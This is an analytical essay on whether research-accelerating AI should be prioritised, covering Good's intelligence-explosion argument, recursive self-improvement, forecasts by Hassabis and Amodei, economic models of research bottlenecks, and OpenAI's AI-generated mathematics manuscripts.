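# Whether to Prioritise Research-Accelerating AI, and How That Priority Shapes AI Races

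## What is research-accelerating AI, and what would it mean to put it first?

Research-accelerating AI is AI whose main effect is to make research faster or cheaper. Some people think it should take priority over other goals because faster research would help with all of them. On this view, a system that shortened the search for new drugs, better batteries and hardier crops would be worth more than direct work on any one of these.

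### Good's argument

The best-known version of the idea comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with a claim about priority: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The ultraintelligent machine would then be "the last invention that man need ever make", since machines would do any later inventing better than people could.

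Good required that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that shorter retellings tend to drop. Without it, the machine might still invent everything there is to invent, but people would not choose what it invented, and Good's argument would give them no reason to want the machine early. The condition is also odd because Good looked to the machine itself for the method of control. He did not argue that the condition would hold.

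Three years earlier Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had described what such machines might do for science. Engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educate it, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. People could then hand it the hardest problems of every science, and medicine would make giant strides every month. His guess for the date was 1978. He allowed that he might be wrong, and that people might have to settle for machines "merely fantastically useful" for retrieving information. An editor of the volume added a doubt that has aged better than the date. Some problems might stay hard even for an excellent machine, if the clues come from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. (The editor's example was psychical research.)

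The philosopher Nick Bostrom later restated the claim in *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), but he was less confident and left open whether the outcome would be good or bad. He wrote that a machine that vastly outperforms the best human brains would be the last invention people needed to make, because it would be better at inventing. Among other things, it could quickly develop medical nanotechnology and weapons of all kinds.

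An argument for priority today can rest on a much weaker assumption than Good's. A system that does ordinary research work competently, in many copies and at low cost, would speed up research without surpassing anyone.

### Three kinds of research accelerator

A research accelerator is any technology whose main effect is to make further research faster or cheaper. Most historical examples are not AI. Whether to prioritise an accelerator depends on how many fields it affects and whether AI research is one of them.

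A single-field accelerator helps one area of science. For example, AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. This is very useful to biologists and drug designers but not to astronomers.

A general accelerator serves most fields. Carnegie Mellon University's *How Can AI Accelerate Science, and How Can Our Government Help?* sketches a computerised research assistant that reads every relevant publication in a scientist's field and looks for regularities in data from many laboratories at once. The same design could be used in chemistry or economics.

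A universal research accelerator speeds up research in most or all fields, including the AI research that produced it. Parts of such a system already exist. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, points to FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which search for new algorithms. Some of the algorithms they find go back into the infrastructure used to develop AI.

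However, an AI system could have feedback without breadth. It might become superb at AI research but remain mediocre at everything else, which would make it a single-field accelerator whose field is AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this possibility, in which "narrow" skill at optimising AI could advance much faster than the "broad" skills that the rest of the economy needs. Anthropic, one of the frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable AI systems of their time), expects the opposite. Its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* says that systems able to automate AI research would probably have skills that transfer to the rest of science. The essay gives no measurement to support this expectation, and a good part of the case for priority depends on it. If the skills do not transfer, a developer could own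 a system that rapidly improves itself but does not help cure any diseases.

Economists had names for these properties long before today's AI systems. A *general-purpose technology* has applications across many sectors, prompts further innovation in them, and itself improves rapidly. A standard example is the electric motor, which changed manufacturing, farming, shops and house-building. Zvi Griliches used the other term, "the invention of a method of inventing", for double-cross hybridisation in his 1950s work on hybrid corn. Breeders had concentrated on self-fertilisation, which gave them ever more specialised natural varieties. Double-cross hybridisation let them breed many new varieties, each suited to its locality.

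In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019) classify technologies by whether they are general-purpose and whether they are methods of invention. An industrial robot is neither. A self-driving vehicle may be part of a general-purpose technology, but it changes little about how research is done. The algorithms behind functional brain scanning gave neuroscience a new research method but have little use outside that field. They think deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large bodies of data, has the potential to be both, as optical lenses were when they were used in spectacles as well as in microscopes and telescopes. They call this discussion largely speculative, then examine papers and patents from 1990 to 2015. They find that publications on learning systems shifted markedly towards applications, especially after 2009.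 This is evidence that the technique was spreading to many uses, but a count of publications cannot show whether research in those areas went any faster.

### Recursive self-improvement and the order of technologies

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help to build their more capable successors, which then do the same. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through a system of AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computers, as well as through a program rewriting its own code. The loop is recursive if the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next, which an assistant that saves researchers time does not by itself establish. Definitions differ in how much they require. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet".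 *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also counts weaker loops that still involve people, and considers these arguably at work already. Chen and colleagues describe a system that improves against a fixed outside test as performing bounded self-refinement, and call it open-ended only if it also alters the test or the process by which it improves. Nearly all the work in their survey is bounded.

Even a complete loop need not produce an explosion, whatever Good thought unquestionable. Cunningham and colleagues set out the missing condition. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. Let *C* be the capability of the resulting AI, and let *Ȧ* be the rate at which new efficiency gains arrive. A rise in *A* affects *Ȧ* along two routes. Past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, and a more efficient method yields a more capable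 AI, which helps with the search. An elasticity measures the strength of each link: it is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. Progress accelerates under its own power, with no extra people or chips, only if

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1% rise in efficiency speeds up new gains by 0.4% directly. It also raises capability by 0.5%, and each 1% of capability speeds up new gains by 0.8%, which adds another 0.4%. Efficiency has then grown by 1% but the flow of gains by only 0.8%, so growth in percentage terms slows down, even though AI systems keep improving their successors. If each 1% of capability sped up new gains by 1.4% instead, the total would be 1.1% and progress would accelerate. These values can also change over time. A bottleneck, meaning a slow step that limits the whole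 process, can pull the total back below 1%, and human judgement, experiments or data could each become one. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case in which capability goes to infinity in finite time. Used more loosely, the phrase means any period in which the loop makes AI progress accelerate sharply.

Differential technological development is the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones to change the order in which they arrive. Bostrom (2002) introduced the term in *Existential Risks*. He argued that bans are weak because somebody will probably build any technology with large commercial potential, but that governments and funders can still affect how soon it comes and what comes before it. They can, for instance, promote vaccines and sensors while delaying biological weapons. A universal research accelerator is hard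 to place in this scheme because the same system might speed up work on both the vaccine and the weapon. Bostrom considered developments that help attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless they come from countries one considers responsible. He nevertheless put superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, because it could help against other dangers.

### Three meanings of "first"

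People who want research-accelerating AI to come first may be talking about dates, about money or about computer chips.

Good's opening sentence refers to "early construction", so it is about timing. Putting research-accelerating AI first in this sense means having it before certain other technologies. One could achieve this by speeding up the accelerator or by delaying the others, and the priority implies no particular level of spending. Order also matters once the accelerator exists. *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation* considers what to build first in a world where automated exploration cuts years of engineering to months or weeks. It favours scientific tools and medical advances over systems that would weaken biosecurity.

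For a state or a charitable funder, prioritising research-accelerating AI is a budget decision about whether the next million should go to AI for research or to malaria nets, laboratories or roads. The usual argument for public money is that markets neglect research tools. As Cockburn and colleagues explain, whoever invents an early-stage tool has trouble collecting a share of the value of discoveries that others later make with it. Fist, Burga and Hwang apply this argument to AI in *Preparing for Launch*, an essay for the American think tank IFP. They write that technological progress does not deliver solutions to the most important problems first, and that commercial incentives may leave some useful applications unbuilt, such as AI that automates the replication of scientific results. IFP also considers timing, looking for the right sequence of technologies for the United States, with defensive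 ones ready in time. But decisions about funding and timing can be made separately. A health ministry could give single-field tools the largest line in its budget without having a view on when a universal accelerator should arrive.

A developer's scarce resource is computing power. The same chips can run experiments on new models or answer customers' requests, and the experiments bring in no immediate revenue. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI laboratories often devote a large part of their computing power to experiments. They ask companies to publish, among other figures, a breakdown of their research spending on people, data, experiments and running AI researchers.

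*Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, gives a reason to expect companies to put customers ahead of research. It argues that most AI systems will work on, and earn their revenue from, tasks unrelated to research. One of its grounds is that most of the value of research goes to others rather than to the company that pays for it. That is a good reason for a company to serve customers first, but it is also the textbook reason for a government to subsidise research. It applies less to a developer's research on its own models, where some of the gain comes back in the next product.

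So someone can consistently accept one of these priorities and reject another. A developer may believe that the accelerator should come before other powerful technologies and still give most of its chips to customers, because their payments buy next year's chips. A writer on the blog Planned Obsolescence accepts the central promise of research-accelerating AI. If we expected a cure for cancer in 2200, the writer thinks there is a good chance we would have it within years of AI that can do human research work. The writer adds that about 150,000 people die every day and that nearly all of those deaths are in some sense preventable, but still wants the development of powerful AI to go a lot more slowly.

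So far the decision has been treated as one party's, but several parties are making it. Dean Ball writes in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) that every frontier developer's roadmap publicly includes AI agents that build their own next versions as a milestone. In the 2018 working-paper version of their study, Cockburn and colleagues already expected the rewards of AI-driven research to bring "a period of racing" for data sets and algorithms. In 1962, Good wanted there eventually to be a single machine under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. He supposed that an American and a Russian machine would settle matters by connecting themselves together. Without such a link, anyone who proposes to put research-accelerating AI first has to answer both whether the priority is right, in any of its three senses, and how it affects competition among those who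 act on it.

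## Why might it come before direct work on other problems?

The usual argument for building research-accelerating AI first is that researchers can't solve all of the world's important problems in the time available. Whether building it is better than direct work depends on how much direct work each field would lose as a result, and on whether someone else would build it anyway.

### Hassabis's two steps

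Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has held this view since before the company existed. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, he recalled the business plan he took to investors in 2010. Step one was to solve intelligence, by which he meant building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Step two was to use it to solve everything else, by which he meant all the big questions of science and medicine. He thought there were too many of these to tackle in one lifetime, so he decided to build a tool that would help the best scientists in every field.

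According to *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis chooses what DeepMind works on by looking for "root node" problems, whose solution opens whole new branches of research. One was predicting the shapes of proteins. Structural biologists had worked out about 150,000 structures over several decades, and AlphaFold learned enough from these to predict some 200 million more in about a year.

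AlphaFold is good evidence that a research tool can be worth far more than the same effort spent on individual results. It is weaker evidence for building AGI first, because DeepMind built AlphaFold without AGI. Predicting protein structures also suited the methods of the time. Hassabis looks for problems with a vast space of possible answers, enough data (or a simulator) to learn the shape of that space, and a clear quantity to maximise or minimise. Many scientific questions have no such quantity. He also thought AI systems could not yet come up with a hypothesis worth testing. As a test of this ability, he suggested training a model only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it arrived at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

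AlphaFold also depended on direct work. If structural biologists had stopped in 1990 to wait for AI, AlphaFold would have had very little data to train on.

According to Mint's 2026 profile *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, but he is not waiting for step one to finish. He has become chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, to concentrate on speeding up science, and he says it is time to actually cure cancer.

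### Amodei's forecast for biology

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a more detailed version of the argument in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicts that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. He defines powerful AI as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and he kept that definition in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*.

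Amodei asks how much extra intelligence helps when the other inputs stay the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Biology is short of clean data, its experiments must wait for cells to grow, and living systems are so complicated that it is hard to isolate the effect of any one part. Many biologists therefore expect AI to help only with analysis. Amodei replies that they should instead imagine a virtual biologist that chooses experiments, directs robots or people to run them, and invents new methods.

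Amodei thinks that perhaps one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are techniques for measuring or altering living things, such as CRISPR gene editing. He gives several reasons to think that a shortage of cleverness limits their number. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill. Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. The successful projects were also often small and unfashionable, so money was not the constraint. Since many such discoveries do not depend on one another, a large number of AI researchers could pursue them at once.

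This is how he gets to a tenfold speed-up. He doubts that a hundredfold speed-up is possible, because some experiments must follow others and each takes a minimum time. He is less worried about clinical trials than one might expect. He argues that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and detecting a small effect takes a huge study. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he expects delays of about a year for drugs that work very well.

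Amodei calls all this a guess, and his historical evidence has other explanations. A scientist who has made one great discovery usually gets more money and better students, which makes a second discovery more likely regardless of skill. CRISPR looks overdue in hindsight, but histories of science usually leave out the neglected ideas that seemed equally promising and failed. An AI would have to predict which ideas will work or test them all, and testing them all would again require slow experiments.

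### When does building the tool first save time?

A simple calculation shows what the argument needs. It is an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose a field has *W* years of work left at today's pace. It gives up a share *d* of its effort for *T* years to help build an accelerator, which then multiplies its pace by *k*. During those *T* years the field still completes (1 − *d*)*T* years of work, and it does the rest *k* times faster. It finishes sooner than it would have without the accelerator if

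$$T+\frac{W-(1-d)T}{k}<W,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad T<\frac{W(k-1)}{k-1+d}.$$

With 30 years of work left, the longest construction time that still pays off is as follows.

| Speed-up *k* | All effort diverted (*d* = 1) | A tenth diverted (*d* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 years | 20 years |
| 3 | 20 years | 28.6 years |
| 10 | 27 years | 29.7 years |

The share diverted matters most when the speed-up is small. This is why universality is so important to the argument. A tool that helps only one field must usually be paid for by that field, but if twenty fields of equal size split the cost of a universal accelerator, each gives up a twentieth of what it would have cost one of them alone. An accelerator that makes research only 20% faster could then be worth a long wait. (How large *k* really is in different fields is a separate and much harder question.)

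However, people also want results before a field finishes its work. Suppose it takes ten years to build an accelerator with *k* = 3. A field that diverts all its effort to building it finishes in year 20 instead of year 30, but is behind where it would have been until year 15. If the field is malaria research, people die in those years because results come later. A field that diverts only a tenth of its effort finishes in year 17 and catches up six months after the accelerator arrives.

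The accelerator may also fail. If everyone returns to their old jobs after ten years, a field that diverted everything has lost ten years, which is as much as it stood to gain, so the gamble needs a better than even chance of success. A field that diverted a tenth has lost one year for a chance of saving thirteen, so a chance of about 7% is enough. The case for a small shared investment is therefore strong even if one is fairly sceptical about AI, but the case for dropping everything else is not. These calculations assume the accelerator is harmless, and Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing considers what changes if it is not.

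### What does one more contributor add?

So far the comparison has been between having an accelerator and never having one. That doesn't match the choice most people face now, because developers will keep trying to build one whatever those people decide. If an accelerator is coming anyway, extra effort only makes it arrive sooner.

With *k* = 3 and *d* close to zero, getting the accelerator one year earlier ends a field's work about eight months sooner. With the accelerator, the field needs about four months to do the work it would otherwise have done in that year. A larger speed-up saves more time, but never more than a year.

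A funder can use the same figures as a rough test. Suppose the funder could pay for one extra year's worth of a field's research before the accelerator arrives. That work would have taken four months with the accelerator, so doing it early brings the finish forward by four months. If the funder cares only about that field, spending the money on AI instead does more good only if it brings the accelerator forward by more than six months. If the funder cares equally about twenty fields that would all benefit, the threshold falls to nine days.

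Gaining even nine days would be hard because the effort is already very large. When DeepMind started, its entire funding was a couple of million dollars, which Hassabis joked to McDowell's Stanford audience "wouldn't even cover an intern these days". In 2010 a donor with two million dollars could have doubled the budget of a laboratory that later became very important. Suppose that the accelerator is three years away and that a funder adds 1% to the whole world's spending on it until then, which few charities could afford. Even if progress rose in exact proportion to money, the accelerator would arrive only eleven days earlier. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, since some of the money would bid up the price of the same chips and engineers.

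A researcher thinking of moving from vaccines to AI faces a similar problem. If an AI developer would otherwise have hired someone nearly as good, AI research gains only the difference between them, while the vaccine laboratory may lose much more. Both the funder and the researcher might do better to look for work that developers neglect, such as collecting the data that a field's future tools will learn from. But collecting that data is also direct work on the field, as was determining the protein structures that made AlphaFold possible.

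### Should other causes wait?

Some people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to spend money and time, go further and say that the arrival of powerful AI makes present work on other causes useless or nearly useless. One argument is that a superintelligent and well-behaved AI will solve the other problems for us. Another is that a badly behaved one will kill everyone, in which case no other work will have mattered. A more cautious argument is that AI will change the world so much that today's plans will be obsolete, so it is best to save resources and plan again afterwards.

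Only the promise that AI will solve our problems is a reason to build a research accelerator sooner, because fear of catastrophe supports working on safety or building more slowly.

The promise of research-accelerating AI is also most convincing where the main obstacle is a lack of knowledge. Very good treatments for HIV already exist, but American political decisions have taken away much of the money and infrastructure that delivered them to patients, and a better drug would not have prevented that. The promise is also stronger where nobody is using AI to work against the goal. Nobody will use it to make malaria more resistant to drugs, but meat companies can use it to make factory farming more profitable while others use it to develop substitutes.

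Factory farming is a useful test because the two sides disagree about where the difficulty lies. Once AI had found a cheap way to make cultured meat, it seems that companies could build an industry to replace animals in perhaps a couple of years, rather than many. AI could find processes that are easier to build, investors would have more money and a proven design to fund, and firms could build many plants at once. The remaining objection is that people may refuse the new meat and governments may forbid it. Very low prices might overcome that reluctance too, but AI research alone doesn't guarantee that they would.

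The argument from catastrophe is weaker than it seems. A 10% chance that AI kills everyone would, by itself, reduce the expected value of work on malaria by only 10%. People have also been wrong before in expecting a single technology to decide everything. In 1951 Bertrand Russell predicted that, barring something quite unforeseeable, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism or a world government. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy and conventional armies continued to matter.

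Waiting for better tools has a half-serious precedent in computing. In 1999 Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, asked when scientists with a fixed budget should put off buying a computer. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. A calculation that takes *N* months on today's machine will then finish after

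$$s+N\cdot 2^{-s/18}$$

months if the scientists wait *s* months before buying. Waiting helps only if *N* is more than about 26. For a calculation of 41.2 months, the best plan is to do nothing for a year, and it saves just over three months. *Simulations* (2012) presents the same problem as a contest between a group that starts at once and a group that waits, with the same threshold. It adds the warning that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point.

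The result assumes that early starters cannot switch to a newer machine. A research programme can usually adopt AI when it arrives, so starting now does not make it finish later. Waiting does save money, which might buy three times as much research afterwards, and that matters to a foundation with an endowment. But the foundation's experts will find other jobs if it stops paying them, and some benefits are needed now. Insecticide-treated bed nets last about three years, so the decision to buy them depends little on what AI will be able to do in the 2040s.

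Defenders of the AI priority can stop calling other work "useless" and keep most of their conclusion. They can argue instead that AI may lower the value of other work by 50% to 90%, or that it may be important enough to outweigh even projects whose value it doesn't affect. A farm-animal campaign that kept 30% of its value could still be worth less than a good AI project. The objections about HIV, nets and cultured meat don't defeat this weaker claim. But no single discount fits every cause. Restrictions on buying the ingredients for biological weapons become more valuable if AI makes the necessary knowledge easy to get. Donors also can't infer from AI's overall importance how much good the next million dollars spent on it would do.

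### Is research where the value lies?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett raise a different objection in Epoch AI's article on broad automation. They think that automating ordinary work would be worth more than automating research, and they name Hassabis and Amodei among those who wrongly put research first. They accept, however, that a technology able to automate all research, and nothing else, would add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth.

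American labour productivity rose by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Erdil and Barnett attribute roughly 0.4 percentage points of this, or about a fifth, to public and private research. About half came from giving workers more capital, and much of the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job. The United States spends about twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They argue that automating whatever the economy spends most on would create the most economic value.

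Economic output is a poor measure of the value of medical research. A cheap cure for a fatal cancer might add little to output, and could even reduce spending on hospitals, but patients would value it enormously. Growth statistics also count a new machine as capital when a company buys it, even though someone had to invent it first. Erdil and Barnett accept that the data may understate research's contribution to growth. But they calculate that even if research explained all growth in total factor productivity (the part of growth that extra labour and capital cannot explain), 1% more research spending would raise output by only 0.3%, compared with 0.6% for 1% more labour.

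But these percentages are of very different amounts, and this gives defenders another answer. Suppose that AI workers are scarce at first and amount to 1% of the country's labour. Spread across the economy, they would raise output by about 0.6%. Since research labour is only a twentieth as large, the same workers would increase it by 20%. Epoch AI thinks that research has about a fifth of labour's effect on output for each 1% increase, which still gives a gain of about 2%. Research needs equipment as well as people, and its results take years to arrive, so the true figure would be lower. It would have to be lower by more than two-thirds before ordinary work was the better use. So research may be the best place for the first AI workers even if ordinary work accounts for most of the value once they are plentiful. (A private company would still care about how much of that value it could keep.)

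Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will be able to do research before it can do ordinary jobs. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists perform, they judged that abstract reasoning was enough for only six, and for only one of the five most important. The others require, for example, laboratory skills, equipment or long coordination with other people. An AI that could do all of this could already do many other jobs. This is a good argument against expecting AI to replace medical scientists early, but a weaker one against expecting it to accelerate research early, since AI can be useful without doing the whole job. AI research may also be an exception, because it takes place mostly on computers, allows for failed attempts, faces little regulation and is the work that AI companies understand best.

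If AI can automate offices and factories before it can accelerate research, there is less reason to prioritise research-accelerating AI, though its benefits remain. Companies would develop the necessary abilities to sell automation, and research-accelerating AI would follow without anyone having prioritised it.

Even broad automation might not bring rapid growth. Jones and Tonetti model an economy that gradually automates the production of both goods and ideas. Growth accelerates, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and only 19% higher by 2060. This is because of what they call weak links. When tasks cannot easily replace one another, the ones that people still do limit total output. Experiments would likewise limit progress in a laboratory where AI had automated everything else.

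## How much would it speed up different fields?

The earlier calculations, on whether to build a tool first, used the same speed-up, *k*, for every field. A real accelerator would speed up some sciences more than others, because they differ in how much of their work an AI can do. An AI system useful to every science could still make one ten times faster and another only a third faster.

### Steps that stay slow

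Suppose that a research project consists of steps that must follow one another, and that AI makes a share *s* of the work *p* times faster. If the project used to take a year, the untouched steps still take 1 − *s* of a year, and the rest now takes *s*/*p*. The whole project therefore becomes

$$k=\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/p}$$

times faster. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the project takes 0.28 years, so it goes about 3.6 times faster. If AI can help with only half of the work, the project never goes more than twice as fast, even if that half takes no time at all.

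| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

As AI improves, the gap between different fields' speed-ups widens. Suppose a mathematician spends 95% of her time on work that AI can do, and a drug developer spends 50%. (I invented both shares.) The mathematician's speed-up is about four times the drug developer's when AI does this work ten times faster, and more than eight times when AI does it a hundred times faster.

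The formula leaves out two ways to get around a slow step. A laboratory can move money from steps that have become cheap to steps that are still slow, for example by running ten experiments at once. AI may also replace the slow step with a faster one, as AlphaFold did for many experiments that structural biologists used to need.

### Jones's model

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models research as a set of many tasks. A laboratory has a fixed budget and moves money between tasks to make as much progress as it can. People can do all the tasks and machines can do some of them. The machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI.

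Three things determine how much AI helps: the share of tasks that machines can do (γ), how productive machines are at those tasks (*M*), and how strong the bottlenecks are (θ, where lower values mean that slow tasks hold back overall output more). For example, two equally important tasks might each have an output of 1 before one of them becomes a million times more productive. If θ is 1, overall output is the simple average of the two and rises to about 500,000. If θ is −1, it is the harmonic average and stays below 2, however productive the faster task becomes.

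Jones's main formula gives the rate of progress when the laboratory spends its budget as well as possible:

$$\frac{\dot Z}{Z}=\frac{\zeta Z^{\varphi-1}D}{\left[\gamma\left(\frac{\mu}{M}\right)^{b}+(1-\gamma)\left(\frac{w}{H}\right)^{b}\right]^{1/b}},\qquad b=\frac{\theta}{\theta-1}.$$

*Z* is whatever the research is meant to improve, such as survival with a particular heart disease, and the left-hand side is its growth rate. *D* is the budget, μ/*M* is the cost of a unit of machine work, and *w*/*H* is the cost of a unit of human work. The constant ζ converts effort into progress, and φ reflects whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. The expression in square brackets measures the average cost of doing research. AI can lower it by making machine work cheaper or by taking over tasks from people. When θ is extremely low, the model's result matches Amdahl's law, except that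 *s* is now a share of spending rather than time.

Official statistics put labour at about two-thirds of research spending, so Jones often assumes that machines account for the other third. Suppose θ is −1. If AI made machines infinitely good at everything they do now, progress would be only 2.25 times faster. If AI could do only half of those tasks, because the other half need equipment like telescopes and centrifuges, progress would be 1.44 times faster.

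Larger gains depend on AI taking over work from people. If AI became infinitely productive but people kept a fraction *h* of their present tasks, progress could be at most 2.25/*h*² times faster, given the same starting values. The limit is 4 times faster if AI takes over a quarter of people's tasks, 9 times if it takes over half, and 225 times if it takes over nine-tenths. An AI of ordinary ability that can do nearly all tasks may therefore be worth more than a brilliant one that can do only half of them.

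Jones finds that AI can't speed up research tenfold until it takes over about half of human research tasks, however intelligent it is. Amodei's forecast for biology also amounts to a tenfold speed-up. He expects AI to direct experiments as well as analyse the results, so he could accept Jones's model and still expect AI to do that share of the work. Under that model, his forecast depends on how many of a biologist's tasks an AI can do, or can get a robot to do.

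Jones gives no figures for individual fields. He thinks superintelligence could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the tasks are cognitive, but perhaps only modestly in drug development and particle physics. To develop a cancer drug, researchers might identify a mutation, work out the structure and behaviour of the protein involved, and look for a compound that disrupts it without serious side effects. They then test the compound in cells, animals and people. AlphaFold made it far easier to work out the protein's structure, but the other steps still take time. Similarly, in economics, a computer can invert a matrix in a minute that Jones would need his whole life to invert by hand, but economists' understanding of the economy has not improved at anything like that rate.

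The limits depend heavily on θ. Ahmadpoor and Jones had earlier estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Their estimates were negative in every field, with a median of about −1. However, these estimates came from variation in the people on a team, which may be a poor guide to what happens when machines improve. If θ were −0.5, the limit of 225 would rise to 3,375, and if it were −3, the limit would fall to 37.

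These are also only initial gains, and some of the acceleration will fade if discoveries get harder to make as a field advances. But even a small lasting acceleration would matter. Jones calculates that if productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, people would be about 50 times richer after 150 years.

### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

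MacAskill and Moorhouse begin with the amount of thinking that goes into research. The cost of running a model of a given ability has been falling about tenfold a year, and the supply of chips for running models has been growing about 2.5-fold. Together these trends would let the number of AI workers grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. AI effort adds little to the total while it is small, but determines how fast the total grows once it equals human effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it will probably reach that point within two decades, and perhaps within one.

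They estimate that total research effort would have to grow 600-fold over the decade to produce a century of progress. The estimate allows for progress rising more slowly than effort, because the easiest discoveries come first and people working at the same time get in each other's way.

In the essay's conservative scenario, training runs have already stopped growing and AI research does not feed back into itself enough to sustain its own acceleration. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in ten years. (One passage in the essay gives ten billion, which doesn't match the annual rate.) That growth would be enough for more than three centuries of progress. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, the essay rounds the effort needed up to 1,000-fold and multiplies it by ten. The conservative scenario still provides a thousand times that amount.

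The last step, multiplying the effort by ten, seems to be the weak one because it assumes that more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. In Jones's model, more thinking can do so only up to a point. If people keep half of their present tasks and θ is −1, progress will be at most nine times faster whether AI effort grows ten-thousand-fold or ten-million-fold, so the thousandfold margin gives no protection.

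MacAskill and Moorhouse give reasons to think that laboratories won't hold AI back so much. AI researchers could reuse old data, simulate some experiments, and spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the best ones. Investors would have a strong incentive to pay for more equipment and eventually for robots. These are good replies to Jones, whose figures are for a fixed budget and a given division of tasks. But it is hard to estimate from them how much the bottleneck would ease.

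The two sides also combine progress across fields differently. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and other theoretical work could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine stood still. That makes their forecast more likely to come true but less valuable to someone with cancer. Jones expects slow fields to limit how much people benefit from progress in fast ones. Someone cured of cancer can still die of heart disease, so a large increase in lifespan requires progress against many diseases.

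### Mathematics: proofs arrive faster than people can read them

Mathematics is the best place to look for a large speed-up, because it needs no laboratory. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. They contain 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most results came from one fixed procedure, which on average used about as much computing power as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking.

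If each family answers one problem, OpenAI published results for about 9% of the problems it tried. That would be a very high rate for open research problems, but OpenAI chose which results to publish. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to also publish the problems its model failed to solve.

Checking has been much slower. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The cause was a sign error, and the company revised 14 others (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported at the end of November that about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer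 check every step of a proof. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, possibly serious, among those without a Lean proof.

Even when a result has a Lean proof, the argument in the accompanying paper may not have been checked. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint reports that its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes how a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean proof doesn't match the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but anyone who studies the paper may be learning a different argument from the one the computer checked.

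In late October OpenAI announced further results. It said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe fundamental forces, but it kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists examined it. It also announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain problems are for computers, and published that proof along with a Lean version. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that the reviewers include two of the people who proposed the hypothesis, and that they stressed that taking part does not mean certifying the result.

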